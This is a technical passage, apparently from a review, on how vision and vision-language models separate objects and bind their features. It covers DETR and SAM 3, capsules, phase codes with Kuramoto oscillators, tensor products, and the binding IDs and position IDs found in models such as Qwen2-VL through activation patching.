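Labels offer a more direct way to separate objects. If people have marked every dog in the training images, training can penalise a network for reporting one dog twice. DETR, a detector that Nicolas Carion and colleagues at Facebook introduced in 2020, is trained this way. It uses 100 *object queries*, learned vectors that gather information from the image and from one another through attention. For each query, DETR then predicts a box and a probability for every category, including "no object".

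As with slots trained on labels, training first has to match predictions to objects, and it looks for the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost. For an object with category c and box b, and a query with probabilities p and box b̂, the cost is

cost = −p(c) + d(b, b̂),

where d measures how far apart the boxes are. Suppose an image contains two dogs, A and B, and the network has three queries.

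| Query | Probability of "dog" | Box distance to A | Box distance to B | Cost for A | Cost for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Matching A to query 1 and B to query 3 gives a total matching cost of −0.8 − 0.1 = −0.9, the lowest of the six possible assignments. Training then raises query 1's confidence in A and query 3's confidence in B. Query 2 assigns 80% probability to a dog and its box almost fits A, but both dogs are already matched, so training pushes its prediction towards "no object". If each query were instead trained to predict the dog nearest to its box, queries 1 and 2 would both predict A, and the network would report three dogs instead of two.

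Object queries can draw on the same patch, whereas slots compete for patches. The queries learn to predict different objects because the training objective penalises duplicates. After training, the number of queries that predict something other than "no object" is a count of the objects, up to 100.

Average precision, the usual score for detectors, also penalises duplicates. Each true object can match only one prediction, and every further prediction of it counts as an error. Average precision therefore tests individuation more directly than mBO does, although neither compares the predicted number of objects with the true number. On COCO, DETR scored 42, the same as a well-tuned version of Faster R-CNN, the standard detector at the time. Unlike DETR, Faster R-CNN needed a separate step to remove duplicate boxes, but it did better on small objects.

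### SAM 3 and its presence signal

DETR can report only the categories in its training labels. SAM 3, which Meta introduced in *SAM 3* (2025), takes a short phrase and outlines every instance of what the phrase describes. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) contrasts it with its predecessor, SAM 2, which segments whatever a user marks with a click or a box. Given the phrase "ripe apples", SAM 3 must search the whole image for everything that matches.

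Like DETR, SAM 3 uses object queries, each of which can produce the mask of one instance. It adds a *presence token*, a vector that gives a single score for whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image. The final score of each query is the product

final score of query j = presence score × query j's own score.

Suppose the phrase is "apple", the presence score is 0.95, and four queries score 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30. Multiplying each query score by the presence score gives 0.86, 0.81, 0.76 and 0.29, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the model reports three apples.

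Without the presence token, each query's score would have to reflect both whether the image contains apples at all and whether the query's own region is one of them. SAM 3 trains the query scores only on images that contain the concept, and trains the presence score with its own signal. Separating the two improved accuracy considerably, especially on whether the concept was in the image.

SAM 3 also keeps a map of where the concept is. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) writes the map as

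P_s(x) = σ(a_s(x)),

where a_s(x) is the model's score for concept s at pixel x and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The presence score is a separate number, z_s, for the whole image. A user can thus get three kinds of answer from one model. The presence score is a presence code for the concept, the map locates it without separating the apples, and the queries' masks separate them. Only the masks give a count.

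The presence score multiplies every query's score, so an error in it affects every instance. If the presence score in the example were 0.4, no product would exceed 0.36, and the model would report no apples even though its queries had found three. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) describes failures of this kind for concepts that depend on context or structure, such as camouflaged objects and edges. SAM 3's map often located the concept correctly, but a low presence score suppressed the detections. The paper's system, UNVEIL, reads the map directly and learns separately whether the concept is present.

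### Are slots still needed?

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein et al., 2025) argues that the field's main goal, separate representations of objects, has largely been achieved by other means. A pretrained segmenter outlines the objects, and an ordinary vision model encodes each one separately. This works on kinds of images the segmenter never saw in training, and it handles varying numbers of objects without any special mechanism. In the paper's test, OCCAM, a mask isolates an object and a classifier then names it, without further training. Encoding objects this way did much better than using slots.

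One argument for slot models is that they learn to group without any outlines, whereas the Segment Anything project, which produced the first SAM in 2023, assembled about a billion masks. The model itself generated most of them, after people had annotated enough images to train it. For everyday photographs, that work is already done, and others can use the result. Not needing outlines is still an advantage where segmenters fail and outlines are expensive, for example in unusual scientific images. But slot models would have to work on those images too, and the evidence from photographs gives little reason to assume they do.

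Another reply is that a segmenter does not settle what counts as an object. SAM 3 segments people if the user asks for people and shirts if the user asks for shirts, so the user's phrase determines how the image is divided. A slot model has to divide the image without a prompt, but the result depends on the number of slots and on what is easy to reconstruct.

Dev and colleagues see the fixed division as a weakness of slots. Researchers using Li and colleagues' same-object probe can instead raise the score threshold to pick out small objects or lower it to pick out large ones. On COCO photographs, the probe judged pairs of patches correctly more often than three slot models did for small and medium objects. On small objects, it was right 79.2% of the time, against 74.7% for the best slot model. FT-DINOSAUR did better than the probe on large objects, with 75.4% against 71.1%. The comparison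 somewhat favours the probe because it learned from outlines that people had drawn and the slots did not.

The most important objection is that a mask shows only which pixels belong to an object, while a system that answers questions also needs to know the object's colour, category and position. In one experiment, Dev and colleagues changed only the masks and always described an object by averaging the patch tokens within its mask. Averages over FT-DINOSAUR's better masks scored 1,614 on MME and 58.5% on CV-Bench, compared with 1,537 and 56.2% for DINOSAURv2's masks. Better masks therefore do help, as Rubinstein and colleagues' approach assumes, even though mask quality predicts little when the slots' contents also differ. But both scored below the full grid of patch tokens (1,661 and 59.2%), so describing each object by a single vector still lost useful information.

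Rubinstein and colleagues ask how much separating objects contributes to wider goals, such as coping with unfamiliar images. An experiment by Dev and colleagues suggests that separating objects can help without slots. They used a pretrained detector to find the objects a question mentioned, blacked out the rest of the image, and gave the masked image to an ordinary vision-language model. Qwen-2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 81.9% on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, and from 79.3% to 80.2% on CV-Bench.

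## Capsules, phase codes and products: other ways to tie features together

Slots and object queries separate objects by giving each one its own vector. Researchers have also tried to keep an object's features together with a dedicated group of units for each type of thing, a shared phase for the features of one object, or a product of feature codes.

### Capsules and routing by agreement

A *capsule* is a group of units whose outputs form a vector that describes one thing, such as a digit or a pen stroke. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), the vector's length represents the probability that the thing is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, slant and thickness. If a network has one capsule for squares and one for circles, and the image shows a red square and a blue circle, the square capsule's vector points in its "red" direction.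 Swapping the two colours makes it point in its "blue" direction.

Capsules sit in layers, with parts below and wholes above. The network has to work out which whole each part belongs to, and it does so by *routing by agreement*:

1. Each lower capsule i multiplies its output u_i by a learned matrix W_ij. The result, û_ij = W_ij u_i, is a prediction of the output of higher capsule j.
2. All scores b_ij start at 0.
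3. The scores become coupling weights: c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σ_k exp(b_ik), where k runs over the higher capsules.
4. Each higher capsule adds up its weighted predictions: s_j = Σ_i c_ij û_ij.
5. A squashing step keeps the direction but brings the length below 1: v_j = (‖s_j‖² / (1 + ‖s_j‖²)) · s_j / ‖s_j‖.
6. Each score b_ij rises by û_ij · v_j, which is large when the prediction agrees with the result. The network goes back to step 3, for three rounds in all.

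Suppose the lower capsules have found a loop and a tail, and the higher ones stand for 6 and 9. If the tail sits above the loop, both parts predict the same pose for a 6, say (2, 0), but conflicting poses for a 9, (2, 0) from the loop and (−2, 0) from the tail. In the first round all coupling weights are 0.5. The weighted predictions for the 6 add up to (2, 0), which squashing shortens to (0.8, 0), while those for the 9 cancel. Each part's score for the 6 therefore rises by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and its coupling to the 6 rises from 0.50 to 0.83, then to 0.97 after another round.

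Each part's weights sum to one over the candidate wholes, so the wholes compete for parts, as slots do in slot attention. But each capsule has a fixed type, while a slot can hold any object.

### One instance of a type per location

A capsule layer has one capsule of each type at each location, so it can represent at most one instance of each type there. Sabour and colleagues chose this limit, motivated by crowding in human vision. The limit removes the binding problem within a location, because the properties in a capsule's vector can belong to only one instance.

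The lower layers of their network cover the image with a grid of capsules, so two similar strokes in different places have different capsules. The top layer has a single capsule per digit for the whole image. Suppose the parts of a 5 on the left contribute (2, −1) to the capsule for 5, and those of a 5 on the right contribute (2, 1), where the second number encodes left or right. The sum is (4, 0), which describes one 5 in the middle, where there is nothing. Its length after squashing is 0.94, compared with 0.83 for either 5 alone. The length also can't serve as a count, because it can never exceed 1.

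The main test of separation left this case out. Sabour and colleagues overlaid pairs of handwritten digits, with an average overlap of 80% between their bounding boxes, but the two digits were always different. They took the two longest digit capsules as the answer, so the network did not have to count the digits. Its error rate was 5.2%, against 8.1% for a convolutional network with about twice as many parameters. With only one round of routing the error rate was 7.5%, so most of the gain came from the later rounds. On single digits the extra rounds made little difference (0.25% against 0.29%), which suggests that routing helps mainly when objects overlap.

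### Why capsules did not scale

An ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The first convolutional networks tested on that set did about as well. Sabour and colleagues blamed the error rate on the varied backgrounds, which the capsules had to account for along with the object.

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) report in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* that the best capsule model had still reached only 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best transformers and convolutional networks were at 90% to 91%. To find out why, they trained 121 versions of the original capsule design on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In a network with 16 capsules in each middle layer, a typical middle capsule sent its output to fewer than two of the 16 capsules above it, whatever the image. Routing was therefore nearly fixed,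 although it is meant to adapt to the image.

In the deepest middle layer of that network, 63% of the capsules also became permanently inactive, and in other versions the figure reached 84%. Mitterreiter and colleagues trace this to the training signal. A capsule's weights change in proportion to its activity, and the signal that could raise its activity is proportional to its weights, so once both are small they stay small. Networks that split every output equally among the higher capsules did better than networks with learned routing.

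These tests used images with one main object, where equal splitting may be good enough. The results are consistent with routing helping on overlapping digits, but they show that training deeper networks on single objects does not produce the hierarchy of parts and wholes that capsules were meant to have. Mitterreiter and colleagues studied mainly the original design, and expect similar problems in the many variants that compute coupling weights the same way. Slots should be less likely to become inactive, since they all share one set of weights.

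### Synchrony in the brain

A phase code keeps ordinary feature units and adds a tag to their activity, which in the brain could be the timing of nerve impulses. Suppose the neurons for "red" and "square" fire together every 25 milliseconds, and those for "blue" and "circle" fire together halfway between. Swapping the colours would leave every neuron's firing rate the same, but "red" would now fire together with "circle". A later neuron that responds only to simultaneous inputs could tell the two pictures apart.

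The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* credits the idea that the timing of firing ties features together to Peter Milner and to von der Malsburg, and its later form, *binding by synchrony*, to Wolf Singer and co-workers. Singer's *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* recounts the discovery behind it, which was that neurons in the visual cortex of kittens fired in step to within milliseconds when they responded to one continuous contour, even when they were up to 7 millimetres apart. The hypothesis is attractive because it would let several objects each have their own rhythm at the same time.

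Roelfsema, who co-wrote some of the early papers on synchrony, now argues that it has nothing to do with binding. Synchrony in the fast gamma range (30 to 80 cycles per second) disappears over a few millimetres of cortex, but the neurons that respond to a giraffe's head and legs can be centimetres apart. Gamma synchrony between brain areas is weak, and signals take several milliseconds to travel between them, which puts the areas out of phase.

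The most direct evidence on whether synchrony binds features comes from monkeys that had to attend to one curve and ignore another. If it does, neurons responding to the same curve should fire in step more than neurons responding to different curves. Synchrony was equally weak in both cases, with correlations of about 0.01, and one monkey showed none. In a separate experiment, mice had neurons in their visual cortex activated with light. They detected a burst of impulses delivered within 3 milliseconds no better than the same number spread over 100 milliseconds, so precise timing did not make the signal more effective. However, activating neurons with light is unnatural, and the experiment tested detection, not grouping.

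### Binding by raised firing rates

Roelfsema proposes instead that the brain binds features by raising the firing rates of all the neurons that respond to one object. The first response to an image, as signals travel from lower to higher areas, reflects only each neuron's tuning. Neurons that respond to the selected object then fire faster, and the increase spreads to neighbouring neurons along connected contours and regions of similar colour. In the curve task, neurons that responded to the start of the chosen curve increased their firing before those that responded to points further along it.

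A firing rate also depends on contrast, so a high rate could indicate that a feature is bright instead of part of the selected object. Roelfsema proposes that attention strongly affects some neurons and barely affects others, so later areas can compare the two groups to separate the grouping signal from the contrast.

Experiments in mice provide evidence that the later response is necessary for detecting some figures. When researchers silenced the visual cortex just after the first wave of signals, the mice could still detect a striped patch on a grey background but not a figure that differed from its background only in texture.

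This scheme binds one object at a time, because a raised firing rate distinguishes the selected object from everything else but doesn't separate the unselected objects from one another. People searching through several tangled curves do seem to trace them one at a time. In a press release from his institute, republished by Medical Xpress as *How does our brain create a coherent image* (2023), Roelfsema acknowledges that many scientists still believe in synchrony.

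### Two phases, two objects

Artificial networks can use phases whether or not the brain does. In a complex-valued network, each unit's output has a length, which encodes how strongly a feature is present, and an angle, or phase, which encodes which object the feature belongs to. If a red square has an angle of 0° and a blue circle 180°, the units for red, square, blue and circle output (1, 1, −1, −1), because an angle of 180° turns 1 into −1. For a red circle at 0° and a blue square at 180°, the outputs are (1, −1, −1, 1). A unit that adds "red" and "square" gets 2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

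If one unit responds to two red objects with phases of 0° and 180°, its output is 1 + (−1) = 0, and it no longer detects red. With phases of 0° and 90°, the sum has length 1.41 and a phase of 45°, which matches neither object. A network with separate units at each position avoids this problem until it pools across positions.

One way to find suitable angles is the *Kuramoto model*, a set of equations that physicists use for coupled oscillators. Each oscillator i has an angle θ_i that changes at the rate

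dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j J_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i),

where ω_i is the oscillator's own speed. If J_ij is positive, the angles of i and j move together, and if it is negative they move apart. Take four patches, two on a square and two on a circle, with J = 1 within each object, J = −1 between the objects, and ω = 0. With arbitrary starting angles and steps of size 0.25, the angles develop as follows.

| Step | Square, patch 1 | Square, patch 2 | Circle, patch 1 | Circle, patch 2 |
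|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | 40° | 60° | 100° |
| 1 | −17° | 13° | 87° | 117° |
| 2 | −34° | −21° | 121° | 134° |
| 3 | −40° | −39° | 139° | 140° |

At the start, the second patch of the square is closer in angle to the circle than to the other half of the square. After three steps each object has one angle, and the two angles are almost exactly opposite. But the couplings J already contained the correct grouping. The oscillators turn pairwise couplings into a consistent division of the image, but a network has to learn those couplings, and they will be misleading for two touching dogs of the same colour.

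### From toy images to photographs

For a long time, phase codes worked only on simple images. *Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (2023) replaced the phase angle with a direction in more than two dimensions, which leaves more room for separate objects. On images with many colours, the network tended to group objects of the same colour together. It could handle photographs only when given features from a pretrained vision transformer.

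Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built the Kuramoto equations into the network itself. In their design, AKOrN, each unit is a vector x_i of length 1, and every step updates it by

x_i ← normalise[ x_i + γ (Ω_i x_i + Proj(c_i + Σ_j J_ij x_j)) ].

Here c_i comes from the image, Ω_i makes the vector rotate by itself, γ is the step size, and Proj keeps only the part of the push that turns the vector. The couplings J can come from convolution or self-attention. A readout then takes the length of a weighted sum of the oscillators, which is large if they point the same way and small if they cancel.

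The network learns without labels by producing similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. A clustering program then groups its final features into objects. The table gives the FG-ARI, in percent, for models trained from scratch on rendered scenes.

| Model | Flat shapes (dSprites) | Plain solids (CLEVR) | Textured solids (CLEVRTex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex-valued autoencoder | 51 | 27 | not reported |
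| Rotating features | 88.8 | 66.4 | not reported |
| AKOrN | 87.1 | 94.6 | 88.5 |
| Slot attention | 91.3 | 98.8 | 62.4 |

The best slot method in the comparison scored 92.9 on the textured solids, so AKOrN is competitive there but not ahead. On photographs, AKOrN's mBO was 52.0 on PASCAL VOC, above SPOT's 48.3, and 31.3 on COCO, below SPOT's 35.0. Clustering the features of ordinary self-supervised transformers reached at most 47.3 on PASCAL VOC and 29.4 on COCO, so the oscillators account for a modest part of AKOrN's scores.

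The Kuramoto update contributed more on the textured solids, where replacing it with an ordinary update lowered the FG-ARI from 80.5 to 66.2. Two-dimensional oscillators, the closest match to an ordinary phase angle, scored 44.6, compared with 80.5 for four-dimensional ones, because the network using them failed to fit its training data.

The clustering program takes the number of clusters as an input, which Miyato and colleagues set to 4 for every PASCAL photograph and 7 for every COCO photograph. So the scores, like those of slot models with a fixed K, are not evidence that the network can determine how many objects there are. AKOrN's mBO on COCO was also 9 points higher when all objects of one category counted as a single region, much like SPOT's. On simple images that could contain the same shape several times, AKOrN's FG-ARI was 71.3, against 57.0 for repeated self-attention without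 oscillators. Both sometimes failed on overlapping shapes.

Miyato and colleagues also applied AKOrN to Sudoku, where it solved 89.5% of puzzles that were harder than those in training. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) uses a modified version of the AKOrN update because the original was difficult to train on Sudoku Extreme, a harder collection of puzzles.

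### Products of feature codes

Instead of adding the code for red to the code for square, a network can multiply them. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed doing this with the *tensor product*, written ⊗, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Let red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1), and arrange the products in a grid with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. A red square and a blue circle give

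red ⊗ square + blue ⊗ circle = [1 0; 0 1],

and a blue square and a red circle give [0 1; 1 0]. These are the grids of colours and shapes used earlier to count scenes, with numbers in place of ticks. To find the colour of the square, multiply the grid T by the square's code:

T · square = red (square · square) + blue (circle · square) = red,

since square · square = 1 and circle · square = 0. If the codes for square and circle overlapped a little, some blue would leak into the answer.

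Adding the features before multiplying them gives (red + blue) ⊗ (square + circle), which has a 1 in all four cells and so no longer shows which color goes with which shape. The network therefore has to group the features correctly before it multiplies them, because a product can store a binding but does not find it.

It also takes a lot of space. With vectors of 768 numbers, a pair needs 768² = 589,824 numbers, and a third attribute brings the total to about 453 million. Compressed versions fold the grid back into a vector of the original length. The best known, as Wattenberg and Viégas explain, is *circular convolution*:

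z_k = Σ_j x_j y_(k−j),

where the index k − j wraps around at the end of the vector. With the two-number codes above, a red square gives (1, 0) and so does a blue circle, while a red circle and a blue square both give (0, 1). The two scenes remain different, at (2, 0) and (0, 2), but the code no longer distinguishes a red square from a blue circle. Long, random codes make such collisions unlikely, although each further pair adds noise to every reading.

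Evidence that trained networks use tensor products is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a study of CLIP with largely negative results and some positive signs in recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. Uselis and colleagues found their multiplied codes in transformers trained on synthetic scenes.

### Adding the same pair twice

Products record which features go together, but not which object has them. Two identical red squares give

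red ⊗ square + red ⊗ square = 2 (red ⊗ square),

so the number becomes a magnitude. If every object contributes exactly 1, the 2 is a count. If contrast or size also affects the strength, one vivid red square may equal two faint ones, as with the cats in sun and shade. Any later step that rescales the vector to a fixed length removes the count when the squares are the only objects in the picture. And even an exact 2 contains nothing that refers to one square and not the other.

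A position code as a third factor separates them:

red ⊗ square ⊗ left + red ⊗ square ⊗ right.

Reading this with "left" returns one red square only if the position codes are perpendicular. If left · right were 0.5, it would return 1.5 red squares. A square that covers ten patches would also add ten products unless another process had already grouped the patches into one object.

### Instances, identity and scale

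| | Capsules | Phase codes | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical objects | Merge if they share a capsule | Separate if their phases differ, but cancel or blur in a shared unit | Double the vector, unless position is a factor |
| What limits the number of objects | One per type and location | Room for distinct phases | Size of the grid, or noise after compression |
| Largest tests | ImageNet, far behind other networks | Photographs, close to slot models | Mostly synthetic scenes |

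Tracking an object over time, as human object files do, is harder than separating it from its neighbours. A capsule's vector changes as its object moves, and in a grid of capsules the object passes from one capsule to the next. A product with a position factor has the same difficulty, and its vector does not change if two identical squares trade places.

A phase depends neither on what an object looks like nor on where it is, so a dog could in principle keep the same phase as it runs across a lawn. AKOrN doesn't do this because it draws new random oscillators for every image, so the oscillator direction for a dog in one video frame is unrelated to the direction in the next. To keep the phase with the dog, a network would have to carry the oscillators over between frames, as video models do with slots. It would also need somewhere to store the phase while the dog is behind a tree and no patch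 shows it.

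## Binding errors and position codes in vision-language models

Vision-language models usually pass the patch tokens of a vision transformer to a language model, which processes them together with the words of a question. Most of these models have no capsules, phases or product codes, so they have to learn any method they use to keep objects apart during training. Researchers have studied these methods by recording the errors that large commercial models make on pictures with several objects, and by patching the activations of smaller open models.

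### Errors that follow shared features

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on several tasks that psychologists use to study binding in people. Stronger models have since replaced all four, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern of errors motivated much of the later work.

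The visual search task resembles Treisman and Gelade's. In the easy version, the models had to decide whether there was a green circle among 4 to 50 red ones. All four models were right on every image. In the harder version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so only the combination of colour and shape identified it. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. The result was the same with rendered solids, where the target was a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes.

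In Koishigarina and colleagues' version of this search, a linear classifier could usually detect the red sphere from CLIP's image vector alone. CLIP is a different model, but the comparison suggests that a vision-language model may fail a search even when its image representation contains the answer.

Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to count between 1 and 20 objects. Accuracy was very high up to five objects and dropped sharply from six on, which is close to the four to six objects that people can judge at a glance. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Four image generators showed a similar limit when asked to draw up to ten items of one kind.

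Campbell and colleagues attribute both results to interference between objects that share features. But in a picture of identical red squares, a model cannot assign a colour to the wrong shape, so errors on it are failures of individuation, not of feature binding. The models were instructed to describe each object before giving the total. If all the descriptions are the same, they do little to help a model keep track of which squares it has already covered.

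A third task, describing a whole scene, tested feature binding more directly. Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of interference by counting *feature triplets*. A triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that registers these features but loses the pairing may report a yellow X, much as people do in illusory conjunctions. If no two objects are identical, the number of triplets is

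Σ_i (other objects with the colour of i) × (other objects with the shape of i).

Nine objects that cover every combination of three colours and three shapes contain 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 triplets, while nine objects that share no colours or shapes contain none.

The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 solids. The error score was the number of edits needed to turn a model's list into the correct one. Errors rose with the number of triplets and the number of objects. This agrees with the interference account, but the score doesn't distinguish a yellow X that the model invented from a green triangle that it left out. Scenes with many triplets also have fewer distinct colours and shapes, which could make it easier for a model to skip or repeat an object.

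Giving each pair of objects its own image also helped on an analogy task, in which the models had to match a given pair to another with the same relations of colour and shape (same or different). Compared with showing all the pairs in one image, this raised GPT-4v's accuracy from 85% to 100% at listing all the features and from 91% to 99% at solving the analogies. Gemini Ultra 1.5 listed the features perfectly either way but solved only 56% of the analogies with one image and 60% with separate images, so binding errors cannot explain most of its failures.

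### Why reusable features interfere

Campbell and colleagues draw their explanation from a theory of human capacity limits that Frankland, Webb and colleagues set out in full in *No Coincidence, George*. A mind or network that uses the same code for red in every red object can represent combinations of features it has never seen, and can apply what it learns about red things to all of them. But objects that share features then have similar codes, so they are harder to tell apart when the system handles several at once. Frankland and colleagues call this the "curse of generalization".

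One of their examples is a memory test in which people see several coloured squares and, after a delay, judge whether the square at one location has changed colour. A person with one set of codes for colours and another for locations can represent any display, but must also store which colour goes with which location. If two squares are red, the code for red no longer identifies one of them. Similar colours, such as red and orange, cause a similar problem because their codes overlap. Accuracy drops steeply beyond four or five squares.

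Frankland and colleagues think people get around the limit by processing objects one at a time or, after long practice, by learning separate codes for familiar combinations.

Campbell and colleagues conclude from this theory that if vision-language models make binding errors, they must have learned reusable features, since a model with a separate code for each combination of features would have no separate features to mix up. This evidence is indirect, because a model could also fail on a crowded picture if its visual input is not sharp enough.

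Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, examined the codes directly in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They showed it single letters in 16 combinations of colour and letter, measured how similar the resulting tokens were, and compared the similarities with two ideal patterns. If the model reuses features across combinations, a red L should be somewhat similar to a red T. If it has a separate code for each combination, a red L should be no more similar to a red T than to a blue H. The measured similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the reusable-feature pattern and 0.63 with the separate-code pattern.

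If objects that share one feature are half as similar as identical ones, the two ideal patterns correlate with each other at 0.63, because both give each combination a similarity of 1 with itself. A model with purely reusable features would therefore produce about the same figure, so the model's 0.63 is not evidence that it also has separate codes.

In a search task, the same model attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Interference could explain this, but so could a sensible strategy of checking the most similar objects first. The effect became much weaker after Haputhanthri and colleagues trained the model to point to each object in turn.

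### Binding IDs in language models

Text also requires binding. Suppose a passage says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and a question asks for Bob's city. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models attach a *binding ID* to each name and each country. For pair number k, the tokens are roughly

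name token = f(name) + b_name(k),

country token = g(country) + b_country(k),

where f and g give the content, and the two b vectors mark membership of pair k. To answer the question, the model finds the country whose ID matches Bob's.

Because the IDs do not depend on the content, Feng and Steinhardt could estimate the difference between two pairs' IDs by averaging over many passages, and use it to swap the IDs. In LLaMA-30B, swapping the IDs of only the countries, or only the names, cut accuracy from 99–100% to 0–3%. Swapping both restored it to 97–99%, as expected if the model matches names to countries by ID. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

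These IDs are not positions in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position codes so that the two names swapped places, the answers hardly changed. The IDs also carried over between tasks. Those estimated from passages about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on three name–country pairs, where guessing would give 33%.

When two pairs had nearly the same ID, LLaMA-13B's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs. Accuracy was consistently high when the IDs were far apart. The same problem should arise in pictures if the IDs of two objects are too similar.

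### How Qwen2-VL gets from a place to a colour

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) looked for something like binding IDs in Qwen2-VL, another model with about 7 billion parameters. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) extended the work to seven models in a paper with the same title. Given a picture and a caption that mentioned all but one of its objects, the model had to complete the caption.

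The model has to produce the missing description at the caption's last token. At layer 19 of Qwen2-VL, the activations at that token clustered by the missing object's location, regardless of its colour and shape. By layer 27 they clustered by colour and shape, and activations for different locations overlapped. The model seems to work out where the missing object is and then retrieve its features.

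To test this, they patched the outputs of individual attention heads. Suppose the picture shows an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, and the caption is "There is an orange triangle and a". The correct next word is "purple". The researchers used two kinds of altered picture:

- **The triangles trade places.** The missing triangle is still purple, but it is now on the left. If a head's output at the last token encodes a location, copying it into the run on the original picture should direct the model to the left, where the orange triangle is, and change the answer to "orange". If the output encodes "purple", the answer should stay the same.
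- **The purple triangle turns pink.** Its location is unchanged, so a head that encodes only location should have no effect. A head that encodes features should change the answer to "pink".

They scored each head by

s = [M*(new) − M*(old)] − [M(new) − M(old)],

where "old" is the original answer, "new" is the answer that the patch should produce, M is the model's score for a word before patching and M* is its score afterwards. If the model favours "purple" over "orange" by 4 before the patch and "orange" over "purple" by 1 afterwards, then s = 1 − (−4) = 5.

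The heads that responded to the exchange of places were mainly in layers 18 and 19, and Assouel and colleagues call them *ID selection heads*. The heads that responded to the change of colour, the *feature retrieval heads*, were in layers 20 to 27. When the researchers repeated the exchange but patched at the caption's words for the orange triangle, they found *ID retrieval heads* in layers 12 to 16. These locate an object that the caption has already mentioned, so that the model can avoid describing it again. Assouel and colleagues call the location signal that passes between the three types of head a *position ID*.

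If the feature retrieval heads find an object by its position ID, changing the IDs on the image patches should make them fetch the wrong colour. Assouel and colleagues tested this in 2025 with four objects in a two-by-two grid, each covering four tokens, and asked for the colour of one of the shapes. Attention matches queries to keys, so they took the average difference D between the keys of objects at locations A and B over many images, and set

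new keys at A = keys at A + D,

new keys at B = keys at B − D.

The edit did not change the value vectors, which carry the colours. Applying it in layers 21 to 28 made the model give the colour of the other object in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of locations. Applying it only in earlier layers, or in every layer, was far less effective. In a similar experiment on several models, Assouel and colleagues made the change before the model adds its built-in position code to the keys. The position IDs they swapped are therefore a representation the model learned, not just the code its designers supplied.

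In the Qwen models, position IDs reflect an object's place relative to other objects more than its coordinates in the image. Assouel and colleagues placed groups of four objects in different corners of a three-by-three grid, so that the object in the centre was the lower right of one group and the upper left of another. Its ID depended mostly on its place within the group. The LLaVA models showed this less clearly. The IDs also have an order. When Qwen2-VL listed four objects in a regular grid, it went row by row from the upper left in every test image. It followed this order less consistently when the objects were scattered.

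### Errors when position IDs blur

Assouel and colleagues studied how binding errors arise by comparing pictures of very distinct objects with pictures containing every combination of a few colours and shapes. Their nine-object pictures with shared features have the 36 triplets calculated earlier. The position signal was weaker when objects shared features, both at the caption's words and at its last token.

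A plausible reason is that the model has to find a location from features. To locate a red square, it matches "red" and "square" against the patches, but a red circle and a blue square each match half of the description. If 60% of the attention goes to the right object and 20% to each of the others, the retrieved ID is a mixture of three locations. The 2025 version left the exact source of the interference open.

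The researchers then tried to repair the IDs. For each location, they averaged the model's activations across pictures of distinct objects. They inserted that average when the missing object was at the same location in a picture whose objects shared features. The 2025 version replaced the whole activation at the last token in layer 18, which produced the results in the first two rows of the table. The 2026 version replaced only the outputs of ID selection heads.

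| Model | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features after repair | Part of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B, nine objects | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, sixteen objects | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |

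Assouel and colleagues attribute the binding errors to failures of position IDs. Their repair supplied the correct location of the missing object, yet it closed between a tenth and a little over half of the gap. Blurred IDs during selection therefore seem to cause some of the errors, and others may arise when the model matches the ID to patches or reads the features there. The repair may also be imperfect. Assouel and colleagues note that LLaVA 1.5 7B, which gained least, did poorly even on distinct objects, so the IDs they took from it were less precise.

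### Where the position signal comes from

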